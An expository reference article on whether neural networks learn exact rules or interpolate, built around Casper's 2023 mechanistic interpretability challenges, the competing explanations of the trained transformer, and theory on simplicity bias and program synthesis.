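# Do Neural Networks Learn the Underlying Rule or an Approximation to It?

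## What it means for a network to learn a rule

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Often nobody can write down the rule behind the examples, such as the rule for which arrays of pixels show a cat. But a researcher can also start with a known rule by writing a few lines of code that label pairs of numbers, then train a network on some of the labelled pairs and ask whether it computes the same thing as the code or only something close to it. The code is the *labelling function*, the network's answers are its *learned labels*, and an input for which the learned label differs from the code's label is a *mismatch*.

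### Weights, training and the decision boundary

A network can be trained to answer "is x larger than y?" for whole numbers x and y. About the smallest such network multiplies x by one weight and y by another, adds the results, and answers yes when the sum is above zero. With weights 1 and −1, the sum is x − y and the answer is always right. If the weights instead start at 1 and −0.9, the sum for the pair (2, 2) is 0.2, so the network wrongly answers yes. A *loss* measures such errors as a number, and gradient descent, the usual training method, moves each weight in the direction that reduces the loss. Here each step lowers both weights by the same small amount. A few steps might take them to 0.95 and −0.95, and the network then answers correctly for every pair, because 0.95x − 0.95y is positive exactly when x exceeds y.

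Real networks stack many such sums in layers and apply a simple nonlinear function between the layers. This function is most often max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Freeborn (2026) explains in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that a network that uses this function divides the space of inputs into regions and computes a linear formula inside each, so its output is a surface made of flat patches joined at the edges. The *decision boundary* is the border where the answer changes from one label to another. For "is x larger than y?" the correct boundary is a straight diagonal line, but a trained network may produce a jagged one near it.

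Training lowers a network's average loss over a finite set of examples. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) describe how researchers then measure accuracy on held-out examples, which were not used in training, and change the settings and train again if the result is poor. They add that the outcome can depend heavily on the starting weights, which are usually random. Two runs on the same data may therefore produce different networks.

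Many of the networks in this field are transformers, the design behind large language models. A transformer first replaces each input token (a word, a digit, a whole number) with a list of numbers called its *embedding*, which is also adjusted during training. *Attention* then lets each position draw in information from the others, with weightings that depend on the tokens themselves. Attention alone takes no account of order (François Chollet, quoted by Willison on a weblog, October 2024), so designers add a code for each token's position to its embedding. A small, ordinary layered network then processes each position separately. Attention and this small network together make one layer. Language models have dozens of these layers, while the toy models often have one.

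### One function, many programs

"What a network has learned" can refer to its *function*, which pairs each input with an answer, or its *program*, the method it uses to produce those answers. A child who counts on fingers and a child who has memorised the addition table compute the same function for small sums, but they use different programs.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found such a pair of programs inside small transformers trained on addition modulo 59, which is like addition on a clock face with 59 hours. The networks' embeddings placed the numbers around circles. Networks with ordinary attention tended to use the "Clock" method, which adds the two numbers' angles and reads the answer from the resulting angle. This requires multiplying the two inputs together, which attention can do. Networks whose attention was held fixed used the "Pizza" method,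 which takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions and finds which slice of the disc contains it.

The Pizza method is unreliable when two numbers lie opposite each other, because their midpoint is at or near the centre whatever their sum, which makes the slice hard to identify. The trained network compensated by using several circles at once, with the numbers spaced differently on each. When Zhong and colleagues left it only one circle, it answered 32.8% of sums correctly, compared with 91.4% with three. The final answers weren't enough to tell the Pizza and Clock methods apart, so the researchers examined the score the network assigned to each candidate answer. With a single circle isolated, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in those scores and the Clock formula for about 75%.

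Whether two networks have learned the same program depends on the level at which the programs are described, just as two sorting routines may use the same method and differ in every line. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Pizza and Clock networks, though they differ in detail, both carry out an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and the groups together single one out.

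Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, study networks that take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour, so a single picture shows everything the network does. One network, found by an open-ended evolutionary search, draws a skull. They trained another by gradient descent to draw the same skull, and it succeeded, but the activity of its inner neurons looked far more disorganised. They liken this to spaghetti code, full of special cases and copied fragments where one reusable routine would do. A network can therefore produce perfect output with either kind of internal structure. The difference can still matter in practice. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) shows, for simple linear networks, that solutions with identical input-output behaviour differ in how sensitive they are to noise.

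### Exact solutions, interpolation and heuristics

Three kinds of learned solution recur, and the comparison task is small enough that all three can be built by hand. The inputs x and y are integers from 0 to 8, which gives 81 pairs. The training set is the 25 pairs in which both numbers are even, and the other 56 are held out.

An *exact solution* agrees with the labelling function on every possible input. The network with weights 1 and −1 is an exact solution because it is right on all 81 pairs and on any other pair of whole numbers, such as (30, 12).

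*Interpolation* answers for a new input by blending or extending the answers of nearby training examples, without using the rule. One simple version scores each training pair 1 for yes and 0 for no, gives a new pair the average score of the training pairs immediately around it, and answers yes if that average is above one half. For (5, 2), the neighbours are (4, 2) and (6, 2), both yes, so the answer is yes. For (3, 2), they are (2, 2), a no, and (4, 2), a yes. The average is exactly one half, so the answer is no, which is wrong. The same happens for every pair in which x is larger by one, giving eight mismatches, all next to the diagonal.

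A *heuristic* is a partial rule that is right for only some inputs, and a network may add many of them together. For example, a network could combine four heuristics, answering yes if any of these conditions holds and no otherwise: x ≥ 2 and y ≤ 1; x ≥ 4 and y ≤ 3; x ≥ 6 and y ≤ 5; or x ≥ 8 and y ≤ 7. None of the four gives a false yes, and together they get all 25 training pairs right. But their border is a staircase, while the true border is a diagonal, so the network wrongly answers no for four pairs in the corners of the steps: (1, 0), (3, 2), (5, 4) and (7, 6).

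These categories can overlap, because exactness is a property of the function, while interpolation and heuristics describe the program that computes it. If the blend counts an average of exactly one half as a yes, it no longer makes its eight errors and matches the rule across the whole grid, but it is still a blend of stored answers. Outside the grid, a method that extends the nearest stored answer gets (30, 12) wrong, because the nearest stored pair is (8, 8), whose label is no. The four heuristics fail there too. Inputs such as (30, 12) are *out of distribution*, meaning unlike anything in the *training distribution*, the range and frequency of inputs from which the training examples came.

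Whether a test input counts as "nearby" also depends on how inputs are represented. Freeborn recounts an experiment in which Gary Marcus trained a small network to return its input unchanged, using only even numbers. The network handled other nearby even numbers but produced nonsense for odd ones. On a number line, 7 sits between 6 and 8, so testing it looks like filling a gap in the data. But every even number ends in 0 in binary, so a network given binary digits would never have seen a final 1 in training, and 7 would require it to go beyond the data. In a trained network, the embeddings that represent the inputs are themselves learned during training.

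### Why accuracy on held-out examples does not settle the matter

On the small grid, the blend scores 86% on held-out pairs and the heuristics score 93%, so a careful tester would notice the errors. Both scores quickly approach 100% as the range grows. The figures below use the same set-up, with training on pairs of even numbers and one heuristic for each even number above zero.

| Range of x and y | Held-out pairs | Errors of the blend | Errors of the heuristics |
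|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | 56 | 8 (85.7% right) | 4 (92.9% right) |
| 0 to 100 | 7,600 | 100 (98.7% right) | 50 (99.3% right) |
| 0 to 1,000 | 751,000 | 1,000 (99.9% right) | 500 (99.9% right) |

The errors are along the border, which is a thin part of a large square, so a random test of a few hundred pairs from the largest range would quite likely contain no errors.

György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, formalize this as a theorem using a very similar task. They compare the rules "is the left number larger?" and "is the left number larger or equal?" for two numbers of m binary digits each. The rules differ only on ties, and a random pair is a tie with probability 1 in 2^m. A learner that has seen no ties cannot know which rule produced its labels. With 20 binary digits, a tie comes up about once in a million pairs, and the theorem implies that with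 fewer than roughly 500,000 random examples, every learner, neural or not, fails to identify at least one of the two rules with probability at least one quarter. György and colleagues therefore distinguish statistical learning, which aims for a low average error over some distribution of inputs, from exact learning, a notion from Dana Angluin's 1988 work that requires the right answer on every input. Success at statistical learning implies very little about exact learning.

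An older and more general limit comes from E. Mark Gold, who proved in 1967 that no method can identify every computable function from input-output examples alone, however many it receives. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) cites this result as its reason for training on records of a procedure's intermediate actions instead. Gold's theorem concerns the whole class of computable functions, so it doesn't rule out a network learning a particular rule such as "is x larger than y?". It does mean that examples alone never determine the rule, and that the learner needs some preference among the rules that fit them.

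Held-out examples can also share an accidental feature with the training examples. In *What do AI algorithms actually learn?*, Thesing, Antun and Hansen (2019) define a *false structure* as a labelling that matches the true one on the whole training set but differs from it elsewhere. They trained a network to classify a light stripe on a dark background as horizontal or vertical, using 60 images in which the vertical-stripe images were brighter by an amount too small to see. The network correctly classified all 1,000 new images with the same brightness difference, but misclassified all 1,000 images in which the difference was reversed.

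Thesing and colleagues could run that second test because they knew the labelling function and could make any input they liked. Knowing the function also let them check their guess that the network had learned to add up the pixel values and compare the total with 96. If the guess were exactly right, the network's scores would have stayed at 100% and 0% however faint the tint. With fainter tints they drifted to 98.5% and 0.6%, so the guess was close but not exact.

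Tasks with a known rule, such as the one in a 2023 challenge by Stephen Casper, are useful mainly because a researcher can compute the true label of any input and, when there are few enough inputs, list every mistake the network makes. For photographs of cats, a researcher has only the labels that people supplied. The mistakes may form a pattern, as the eight pairs along the diagonal do, and the pattern is evidence about the program the network has learned. This evidence is indirect because different programs can make the same mistakes, or none, so researchers also need *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from its weights and internal activity.

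### Two expectations about training

Researchers come to these tasks with different ideas of what training should produce. One is that it finds compact programs. The appeal is easiest to see in terms of *description length*, the number of bits needed to write something down. For numbers up to 1,000, a plain list of the training labels takes 251,001 bits, one per pair. The 500 heuristics take far fewer, and "x − y is above zero" takes hardly any. If training, or the design of the network, has a *simplicity bias*, a tendency to favour simple functions among those that fit, it should end up near the short description. Freeborn notes that researchers have proposed such a bias to explain *grokking*, a delayed and fairly sudden rise in accuracy on unseen examples long after the network has fitted its training examples. The proposal has its critics. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026)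 points out that classical theory proves a link between generalisation and the simplicity of a whole class of models, which leaves a gap when the appeal is to a preference for the simplest model within a very large class. ("Interpolation" in that title means fitting the training data perfectly, a different sense from the one above.)

The other expectation is that training fits a smooth or local approximation. The textbook *Deep Learning with Python* calls deep learning models "big, parametric curves fitted to large datasets", good at storing information and poor at novelty. This view also has mathematical support. Pedro Domingos proved that the output of a model trained by gradient descent equals its output before training plus a weighted sum over the training examples, in which examples more similar to the new input count for more. Two inputs are similar in this sense if the same small change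 to the weights would move the network's output on both, even if the inputs themselves are not close. Guo, He and Morel (2026) build on this theorem in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* and interpret the formula as a kind of memory, from which the network retrieves and combines stored features.

The formula covers any smooth enough model trained in this way, including one that ends as an exact solution, so it is consistent with both expectations and does not prove that networks only interpolate. Freeborn takes a middle view, that deep networks often learn real regularities, but typically in fragments that are each reliable over some part of the inputs, with some memorised cases among them.

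## A transformer trained on an invented rule for pairs of numbers

In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, published two small trained networks, kept their labelling functions secret and challenged others to recover them. One network sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes, and the other did the same with pairs of whole numbers. A winning entry had to give the labelling function as a program and explain how the network arrived at its answers. Casper writes in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that people who study the inner workings of networks usually pick their own examples and tend to pick ones that suit their methods, so he picked the examples for them.

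Within months Casper had accepted an explanation of the image network that included its rule, and an explanation of the transformer. The second explanation came with an argument that nobody could recover the rule from the transformer, because it had never learned the rule.

### The rule

Casper's code, slightly rearranged, is short:

```python
def label(x, y):
    z = int(x ** 1.5) % 8 - 5       # depends on x alone
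    if x ** 2 < 200 * sqrt(y):      # a curve
        z = z + 3
    if y ** 2 < 600 * sqrt(x):      # another curve
        z = z - 2
    if z < -3 and x + y < 133:      # a straight line
        z = z + 5.5
    return 1 if z >= 0 else 0
```

Both numbers run from 0 to 112, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs. The pairs fit in a square picture with one row for each x and one column for each y.

In the row x = 30, 30 to the power 1.5 is 164.3, which the code rounds down to 164. The remainder after division by 8 is 4, so z starts at −1. At y = 20, the test on the first curve fails, because 900 is more than 200 × √20, about 894. The test on the other curve succeeds and lowers z to −3. The last test requires z to be below −3, so it changes nothing, and the label is 0. At y = 21, the first curve's test succeeds, because 200 × √21 is about 917. This adds 3, so z is 0 instead of −3 and the label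 is 1. The label stays 1 for the rest of the row.

Nearby rows can look much the same or completely different:

| x | Remainder | Labels as y goes from 0 to 112 |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 4 | 0 up to y = 17, then 1 |
| 30 | 4 | 0 up to y = 20, then 1 |
| 31 | 4 | 0 up to y = 23, then 1 |
| 35 | 7 | 1 throughout |
| 36 | 0 | 0 up to y = 41, 1 up to y = 59, then 0 |
| 37 | 1 | 0 throughout |

Rows 29 to 31 have the same remainder, and their cut-offs form a smooth curve. The remainder jumps between rows 35 and 37, and the picture switches from a solid bar of 1s to a solid bar of 0s. The whole picture is a stack of irregular horizontal bars, some cut by curves or by the straight line.

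A hand count from the code finds 43 rows with one label throughout, 50 in which the label changes once and 20 in which it changes twice. That makes 90 changes, of which 74 lie on the two curves and 16 on the straight line. (This count and the estimates below that rest on it are this reference's own calculations.)

### What the network got right and wrong

Casper trained a one-layer transformer on half of the pairs. It receives three tokens (x, y and a fixed filler) and gives its answer at the filler's position. Eight attention heads must carry information about x and y to that position, where a layer of 1,024 neurons processes it. Every number is a separate token with its own embedding, so the network can learn that 30 lies between 29 and 31 only from the training data.

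The finished network answers 98.6% of all pairs correctly. One reader who ran it reported 99.7% on the training pairs and 97.5% on the held-out ones, close to the 97.27% that Casper gave for the held-out half. These percentages work out to about 180 mistakes, roughly 160 on held-out pairs and 20 on training pairs.

Casper noticed that the network's mistakes seemed to occur only near the curved boundaries, while it reproduced the irregular bars very well. One might have expected the reverse, because the curves are smooth and the bars look almost random. A person copying the picture from memory would probably do better on the curves. Casper asked for an explanation and still considered the question open after accepting the winning entry.

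### Two filters joined by an AND

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both challenges together. Heimersheim published their account of the transformer in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* on 25 May 2023, under the forum name StefanHex.

They first disabled most of what attention can do. Normally, the proportions each head draws from x and y vary from pair to pair. They fixed these proportions at their averages over all pairs, and the network still gave its usual answer 92.9% of the time. They concluded that attention did little of interest and went on to study the simplified network.

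With attention fixed, the list of numbers that reaches the filler's position is a sum of two parts, one set by x and the other by y. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that two numbers computed from this list almost determine the network's answer. Each number, which they called a filter, is a score for x plus a score for y. The network answers 1 when both totals are above their thresholds, and the layer of neurons mainly computes this AND.

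With score lists like these, one filter can store a separate cut-off for every row. Suppose the score for each y is y itself and the score for x = 30 is −20.5. The total is then positive from y = 21 onwards, as the rule requires. A score of −17.5 for x = 29 puts that row's change in the right place too. Another filter, with scores that fall as y grows, can end a run of 1s. But nine of the 113 rows go from 1 to 0 and back to 1, and no two filters whose y-scores rise or fall steadily can produce that when joined by an AND. The learned scores are jagged, so the actual filters may have been less restricted.

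Heimersheim and Hobbhahn tested the account with *causal scrubbing*, which swaps internal numbers between inputs that the account treats as equivalent. For example, if two pairs pass both filters, exchanging their filter readings should not change either answer. When they made all the permitted swaps at once, about 94% of the full network's answers stayed the same.

That is good evidence that the account is broadly right, but the remaining 6% is about 750 pairs, four times the 180 that the network gets wrong. The account is too imprecise to explain which pairs those 180 are.

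They concluded that the network had memorised the shapes in the picture in a compressed form. Four lists of scores, with one entry per token, were enough to reproduce more than 91% of its answers. They thought the network had mostly memorised its training pairs and interpolated to the rest, so its weights contained no formula to read off. They did not regard this as a failure, since they had set out to understand the network and had largely done so. They also doubted that knowing the original rule would help anyone predict the network's behaviour. It does help, at least in a narrow sense, because the rule gives the same answer as the network on 98.6% of pairs, which is better than the two filters manage.

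### Casper's conclusion

Casper declared the challenge solved, "just with an asterisk", because the entry contained no program for the labelling function. One of the challenge's main purposes had been to show how hard such a program is to recover. Casper had borrowed training code from earlier work on modular addition, in which a similar transformer did learn an exact method. Results like that can encourage the idea that networks do *program induction*, meaning that they work out the program behind their data. Casper called this idea harmful and said it came from studying hand-picked examples. Casper argued that if networks mostly interpolate, researchers should not expect to find neat algorithms inside them, or to learn much about the world by studying a network that predicts it well.

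Casper described the network as labelling points "by interpolating from nearby ones". If it interpolates, the bars in the picture show that it does so along each row and hardly at all between one row and the next. Row 101 is all 1s, row 100 is all 0s, and row 102 is 0 up to y = 77. Six of the eight pairs around (101, 50) have the label 0, so a method that averaged over the surrounding pairs would answer 0 there and along most of the first two thirds of the row. The network gets the whole row right. The network can treat neighbouring rows differently because each x has its own embedding, and training can give neighbouring numbers very different ones.

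### Row patterns and cut-offs

Later that summer Rick Goldstein, writing as RGRGRG, disputed the claim that the network had no coherent algorithm and offered a rival account in *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*. It starts from the fact that every row of the picture follows one of six patterns: all 1, all 0, 1 then 0, 0 then 1, 1–0–1, or 0–1–0. Anyone who knows a row's pattern and any cut-offs can label every pair in it without the formula.

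Goldstein found four families of neurons in the network that seemed to implement this scheme. One pushes the answer towards 0 on the left of a row, where y is small. Another pushes it towards 0 on the right, a third towards 1 on the right, and a fourth towards 1 across the whole row. Combinations of these give the six patterns. In a row that runs 0–1–0, for example, the neurons that push towards 0 outweigh the fourth family at both ends. When Goldstein kept just one neuron from each family and removed the other 1,020, the sum of the four agreed with the full network on 98.7% of pairs. Goldstein had picked the four deliberately, so this shows that a tiny part of the layer can reproduce nearly all the answers, but not that the network relies on those four neurons.

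One of these neurons comes close to computing a piece of the original rule, the test of whether x + y is at least 133. It pushes towards 0 on the right, and it switches on when its input passes a threshold. In the rows where the straight line x + y = 133 sets the cut-off, that input is the sum of a part that rises roughly with x and a part that rises roughly with y. When Goldstein added the two parts for points on this stretch of the line, the total varied less than the x part alone. The match for one of the curves was much rougher.

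Goldstein also found that attention did more than Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had expected. With all eight heads fixed at their averages, the network kept 92.9% of its answers, as they had reported. Leaving only head 2 free raised this to 97.1%, and leaving heads 2 and 4 free raised it to 98.9%. None of the other heads made much difference alone. Head 2 attends more to y than the other heads do, and Goldstein suspected that it mainly brought y to the filler's position.

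It does that job imperfectly. Goldstein trained a simple classifier to recover the inputs from the numbers at the filler's position after attention, and it recovered x every time but y only 78% of the time. This suggests an answer to Casper's puzzle. The network gets the bars right because it represents the row exactly, but it misplaces the cut-offs because it represents the position along the row only roughly. The errors fit this account. Rows with a single label have none, rows where the label changes once have some, and rows where it changes twice generally have more.

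The table shows how often several simplified versions, and the rule itself, agree with the trained network.

| Compared with the full network | Agreement | Pairs that differ (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Two filters joined by an AND | 91.5% | 1,090 |
| All attention heads fixed | 92.9% | 910 |
| All heads fixed except head 2 | 97.1% | 370 |
| Casper's rule | 98.6% | 180 |
| Four chosen neurons | 98.7% | 170 |
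| All heads fixed except heads 2 and 4 | 98.9% | 140 |

Even the best of these simplifications differs from the network on nearly as many pairs as the rule does. High agreement alone is therefore weak evidence that a simplified version captures the reasons for the network's mistakes. To capture them, it would have to make mistakes on the same pairs as the network, and neither account reports such a comparison.

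Goldstein wrote that the explanation might not be even partly correct, but that if it was right and the earlier one wrong, then a wrong explanation had passed causal scrubbing. The two explanations may be less opposed than that suggests, since filters and neurons both add a score for x to a score for y and compare the total with a threshold. A later section discusses whether a network has one correct explanation at all. In the discussion under the post, Goldstein suggested that interpolation and a coherent algorithm can be compatible, because a network could follow a definite scheme for colouring rows and still find the cut-offs by interpolation.

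### A hand-built network with no mistakes

A transformer with a single layer, like Casper's network, can represent the rule. Goldstein built one by hand at a hackathon in July 2023, and it gives the correct label for every pair (*Embedding and Transformer Synthesis*, 2023).

The network uses the row scheme in its purest form. The embedding of each y contains y itself, and the embedding of each x contains that row's cut-offs, each placed halfway between two whole numbers. In row 40 the label changes from 0 to 1 between y = 64 and y = 65, so the embedding of 40 contains 64.5. One attention head copies the numbers for x to the filler's position, and another copies y. A neuron then subtracts 64.5 from y, and the sign of the result gives the answer. Rows with two changes need separate entries for the middle stretch and for the stretches that reach the edge of the picture. Goldstein gave the edge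 entries a hundred times more weight so that they would override the others in any conflict. The network needs 26 neurons in total.

The hand-built network solves the task exactly without computing a square root or a remainder. Goldstein worked out the cut-offs beforehand and stored them as a table. So the trained network could have reached 100% accuracy without learning Casper's formula.

A preference for short descriptions might not have led the transformer to the formula either. The table needs roughly 900 bits, about 290 to record which of six patterns each of the 113 rows follows and about 610 to record 90 cut-offs. The code for the formula, without comments, is about 160 characters long, or 1,300 bits at eight bits per character. This comparison is loose, because the table also needs instructions for reading it and a denser notation would shorten the code, but the formula has no clear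 advantage in length on a grid of this size. It would have one on a much larger grid, because only the table would keep growing.

Goldstein used the hand-built network to test whether a blurred representation of y could cause the trained network's errors. Adding random noise to the hand-built network's stored y-values produced mistakes near the boundaries, as in the trained network. Goldstein called the test "unscientific" and the resemblance mixed, because one area of errors looked quite different. The test shows that blurring y is enough to produce errors roughly where the trained network makes them, but it doesn't establish that blurring caused the trained network's errors.

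### Why the errors follow the curves

The training data also gives a simpler reason to expect errors near the curves, one that applies to any learner. In a row with a single label, the network sees about 56 training examples, all with the same label. If the learner knew that the row had only one label, one example would be enough to label the whole row correctly. But only the training pairs closest to a cut-off help to locate it. In row 30, the examples at y = 5 and y = 90 don't help determine whether the label changes after 20 or after 22.

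Suppose that in row 30 the training data include y = 19, with label 0, and y = 24, with label 1, but nothing in between. The natural guess is that the label changes in the middle, between 21 and 22, but this gives y = 21 the label 0 when the correct label is 1.

The expected number of such errors is easy to calculate under three assumptions. Each pair has an even chance of being in the training set, independently of the others. The learner knows each row's pattern. And it places each cut-off midway between the nearest training pairs on either side, without using other rows. Let u be the number of unseen pairs between the change and the nearest training pair on its left, and v the same number on its right. Each of them equals k with probability 1/2^(k+1). The guess is wrong on |u − v|/2 pairs, on average if the middle falls on a pair and the learner has to toss a coin. The average of |u −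 v| is 4/3, so each change costs about 0.67 errors. (Changes at the very edge of the picture, or close to another change, differ slightly.)

With 90 changes, that makes about 60 errors, and chance would usually move the total by no more than 15 either way. All of them would lie next to a cut-off, and none in the solid bars. About 82% would be along the curves, because 82% of the changes are there. The pattern that puzzled Casper could therefore arise even if the network had no special difficulty with curvature. The calculation also predicts about 11 errors along the straight line, and Goldstein describes mistakes near all three boundaries.

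The network made about 160 mistakes on held-out pairs, well over twice the roughly 60 expected from this simple method. Even if all 113 rows had two changes each, that estimate would rise only to about 151. A method that also used neighbouring rows would make fewer than 60 mistakes, because those rows often share a curve. For example, cut-offs of 17.5 in row 29 and 23.5 in row 31 suggest a cut-off of 20.5 in row 30, which is correct.

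Gaps in the data thus explain where the mistakes occur, but account for only about a third of them. They also can't explain why the network got about 20 of its training pairs wrong. Goldstein's suggestion that y reaches the filler's position in a blurred form could account for both the extra mistakes and the training errors, since blurring would affect seen and unseen pairs alike. If so, the network approximates the rule less well than simple gap-filling would, at least along the cut-offs.

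### The image classifier, whose rule came out

The companion challenge used the MNIST collection of handwritten digits and a small convolutional network, a standard design for images. Casper chose one image of a "1" as a template and measured every other image's distance from it by adding up the differences in brightness at each pixel. Images at a small or large distance got the label 1, and those at a medium distance got 0.

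Heimersheim and Hobbhahn recovered this rule almost completely. Of the 200 neurons in the last hidden layer, they identified 48 that respond to images resembling the template and 31 that respond to images resembling its negative, with black and white swapped. The other 121 did nothing. The network answers 1 if either group responds strongly enough, and 0 otherwise. Casper confirmed the solution and called it a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. He had some regret about publishing the template as a hint, which one person had used to find the rule without looking inside the network.

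The image network was less accurate than the transformer, with 95.6% on held-out images against about 97% for the transformer. So a network's accuracy is a poor guide to whether anyone can recover its rule. Recovery seems to have depended instead on how closely the rule resembled something that a network computes easily. If the template is purely black and white, with pixels of 0 and 1, the distance from an image to it equals a constant minus twice a weighted sum of the image's pixels, where each weight is the template's pixel minus one half. A neuron computes this kind of weighted sum. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's formula was this sum with an upper and a lower limit, and it matched the network's answers on 96.2% of images. The transformer would have had to compute a power of 1.5 and a remainder from tokens that started as arbitrary symbols, and a table of rows was easier to learn.

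### How far one network's result extends

Casper's transformer is a counterexample to the claim that training always finds the program behind the data. By itself, it can't show how often training does so, because it is one network from one training run. That run also stopped before the network had fitted all of its training pairs. The network can only take inputs from the grid. It has no token for 113 as an input number, so nobody can check how it would extend the rule to larger numbers, which would be the most direct way to tell a formula from a table.

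*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) gives a counterexample to the opposite claim, that transformers can only interpolate. Gray trained small transformers on a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of the three cells centred on it are 1, and 0 otherwise. There are eight possible groups of three, and Gray hid the correct result for one of them throughout training. Changing any one cell in a group reverses the result, so the groups most similar to the hidden one all have the opposite result. Gray proved that a range of similarity-based methods must therefore get the hidden result wrong.

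Some of the transformers got it right, and in some runs they did so every time. After 50 passes through the data, only 8 of 80 runs had succeeded. With longer training on the cases that had failed at first, 47 of 60 runs succeeded. Gray examined two of the fully successful networks and confirmed that they computed the odd-or-even rule.

Gray trained these networks to predict several steps in a row, so a wrong answer for the hidden group led to wrong predictions at later steps, where the correct values were visible. In principle, two steps were enough to work out the hidden answer. In related experiments with a more complicated rule, networks that predicted only one step did no better on the hidden cases than a constant guess. In Casper's task, the answer for a held-out pair next to a cut-off doesn't affect anything the network sees. If y = 20 to 23 are all missing from row 30, that row's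 data fit several cut-offs equally well, and only the shape of the curve across other rows, or the formula itself, can determine which is correct.

Goldstein suggested training Casper's network for longer, or on all the pairs, to see whether its jagged scores would become smooth. Training it for longer on the same half of the data would reveal more, because the held-out pairs could still be used to test it. If its mistakes on those pairs levelled off near 60, the network would be doing about as well as row-by-row gap-filling. If they fell far below 60, it would have to be using the shape of the curves.

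## What theory predicts about rules, interpolation and error

Casper's transformer only approximated its rule, while some of Gray's learned theirs exactly, so we can't tell from single networks what training tends to produce. Mathematical theory could give a more general answer, but some results favour rules and others favour approximation. The theory also suggests a way to tell the two apart, because as the training data grow, a learner that finds the rule should improve at a different speed from one that interpolates between training examples.

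### Deep learning as a search for programs

The program synthesis hypothesis is the boldest claim that networks learn rules. It holds that deep learning works because training searches, with a feasible amount of computation, for short programs that explain the data. Many researchers at AI companies and in mechanistic interpretability believe some version of it.

The model for such a search is *Solomonoff induction*, a method that Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It considers every possible program, discards those that contradict the data and predicts what comes next by taking a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions. A program's weight halves with each extra bit of length, so a 10-bit program counts for 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. On any sequence of data, the method's total loss exceeds that of any other program by at most a fixed amount that depends on that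 program's complexity. No computer can run the full method, and even simplified versions take exponential time.

Proponents of the hypothesis use "program" to mean a solution built from simple pieces, each of which works on only a few inputs. (A piece that took every input at once might just be a lookup table.) Their main theoretical argument for such solutions concerns the number of input dimensions. A textbook theorem shows that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, given enough neurons, but the number needed can be very large. In 1989 DeVore, Howard and Micchelli proved that approximating arbitrary smooth functions to within an error ε takes at least about (1/ε)^(d/r) parameters, where d is the number of dimensions and r measures smoothness. For r = 1 and an error of 0.1, that is about 100 parameters in two dimensions and 10 billion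 in ten.

Photographs have thousands of dimensions or more, yet networks of practical size classify them well, so the functions that people want networks to learn must have some special structure. One hypothesis is that this structure is composition, since a network of modest size can represent anything that a modest circuit of logic gates computes. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues found that a network that generalises from correctly labelled photographs can also memorise randomly labelled ones. The hypothesis would explain this result, since only the correct labels can be produced by a short program.

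Proponents admit that the argument has large gaps. Clear examples of programs inside networks are rare. Nobody has defined what a program is in a space of continuous weights, where one program can change gradually into another with no obvious boundary between them. Nor has anyone explained how gradient descent, which follows only the local slope of the loss, could find programs that would be infeasible to find by enumeration.

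Some researchers hope to fill these gaps with singular learning theory, which studies weight changes that leave a network's function unchanged. *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* raises a serious problem for this approach. Its example is a network with 256 weights that must output zero for every input. The theory predicts an effective complexity of 64 with unlimited data. At realistic amounts of data, the measured value is far lower, and it would approach 64 only with a data set larger than the visible universe. The measurement may still be useful, but the theory's unlimited-data limit doesn't explain the values measured in practice.

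Another critic objected mainly to the name, because "program synthesis" has meant something narrower for about 60 years. This critic agreed that networks favour simple solutions made of parts, but expected them to find fairly simple solutions rather than the simplest. The distinction matters because a network can learn a program without learning the labelling function. Goldstein's row scheme is a program in the proponents' sense, but the transformer that seems to use it still makes mistakes.

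### What random weights compute

A search for short programs needs a bias towards simplicity, and networks seem to have one before training starts. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a network with seven inputs and one output, all of them 0 or 1. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a string of 128 bits, one output per combination, describes the network's function completely. There are about 3 × 10^38 such strings. Valle Pérez and colleagues set the weights at random up to 10 billion times and recorded which functions came out. Some came up very often, and all of those were simple. If all functions were equally likely, practically none would have come up twice.

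Their measure of simplicity, *Lempel-Ziv complexity*, comes from data compression. It counts the stretches of a string that are not copies of something earlier, so 010101… scores low and a random string scores high. They use it as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the string, because no general method can compute that length.

Likely functions have short descriptions because there can't be many of them. At most 1,000 functions can each have a probability of 1 in 1,000 or more, so anyone who knows the network's design can list them and identify any one with a number of about ten bits. But a function with a very short description can still be very unlikely.

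In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested whether this bias affects what training finds. They weakened the bias in some networks by using larger random starting weights, then trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance. The strongly biased network did much better than the weakly biased one on simple targets, but both did badly on very complex targets.

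Even the weakly biased network favoured the simplest functions over the average one by a factor of roughly 10^25. That wasn't enough, because each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of functions. In the strongly biased network, each extra bit roughly halved the probability of any one function, cancelling the doubling.

These experiments are strong evidence that simplicity bias helps networks generalise, but much weaker evidence that networks find the rule. When Mingard and colleagues trained the strongly biased network from 1,000 random starts, the function it reached most often was typically simpler than the target. The weakly biased network typically ended up with a function more complex than the target.

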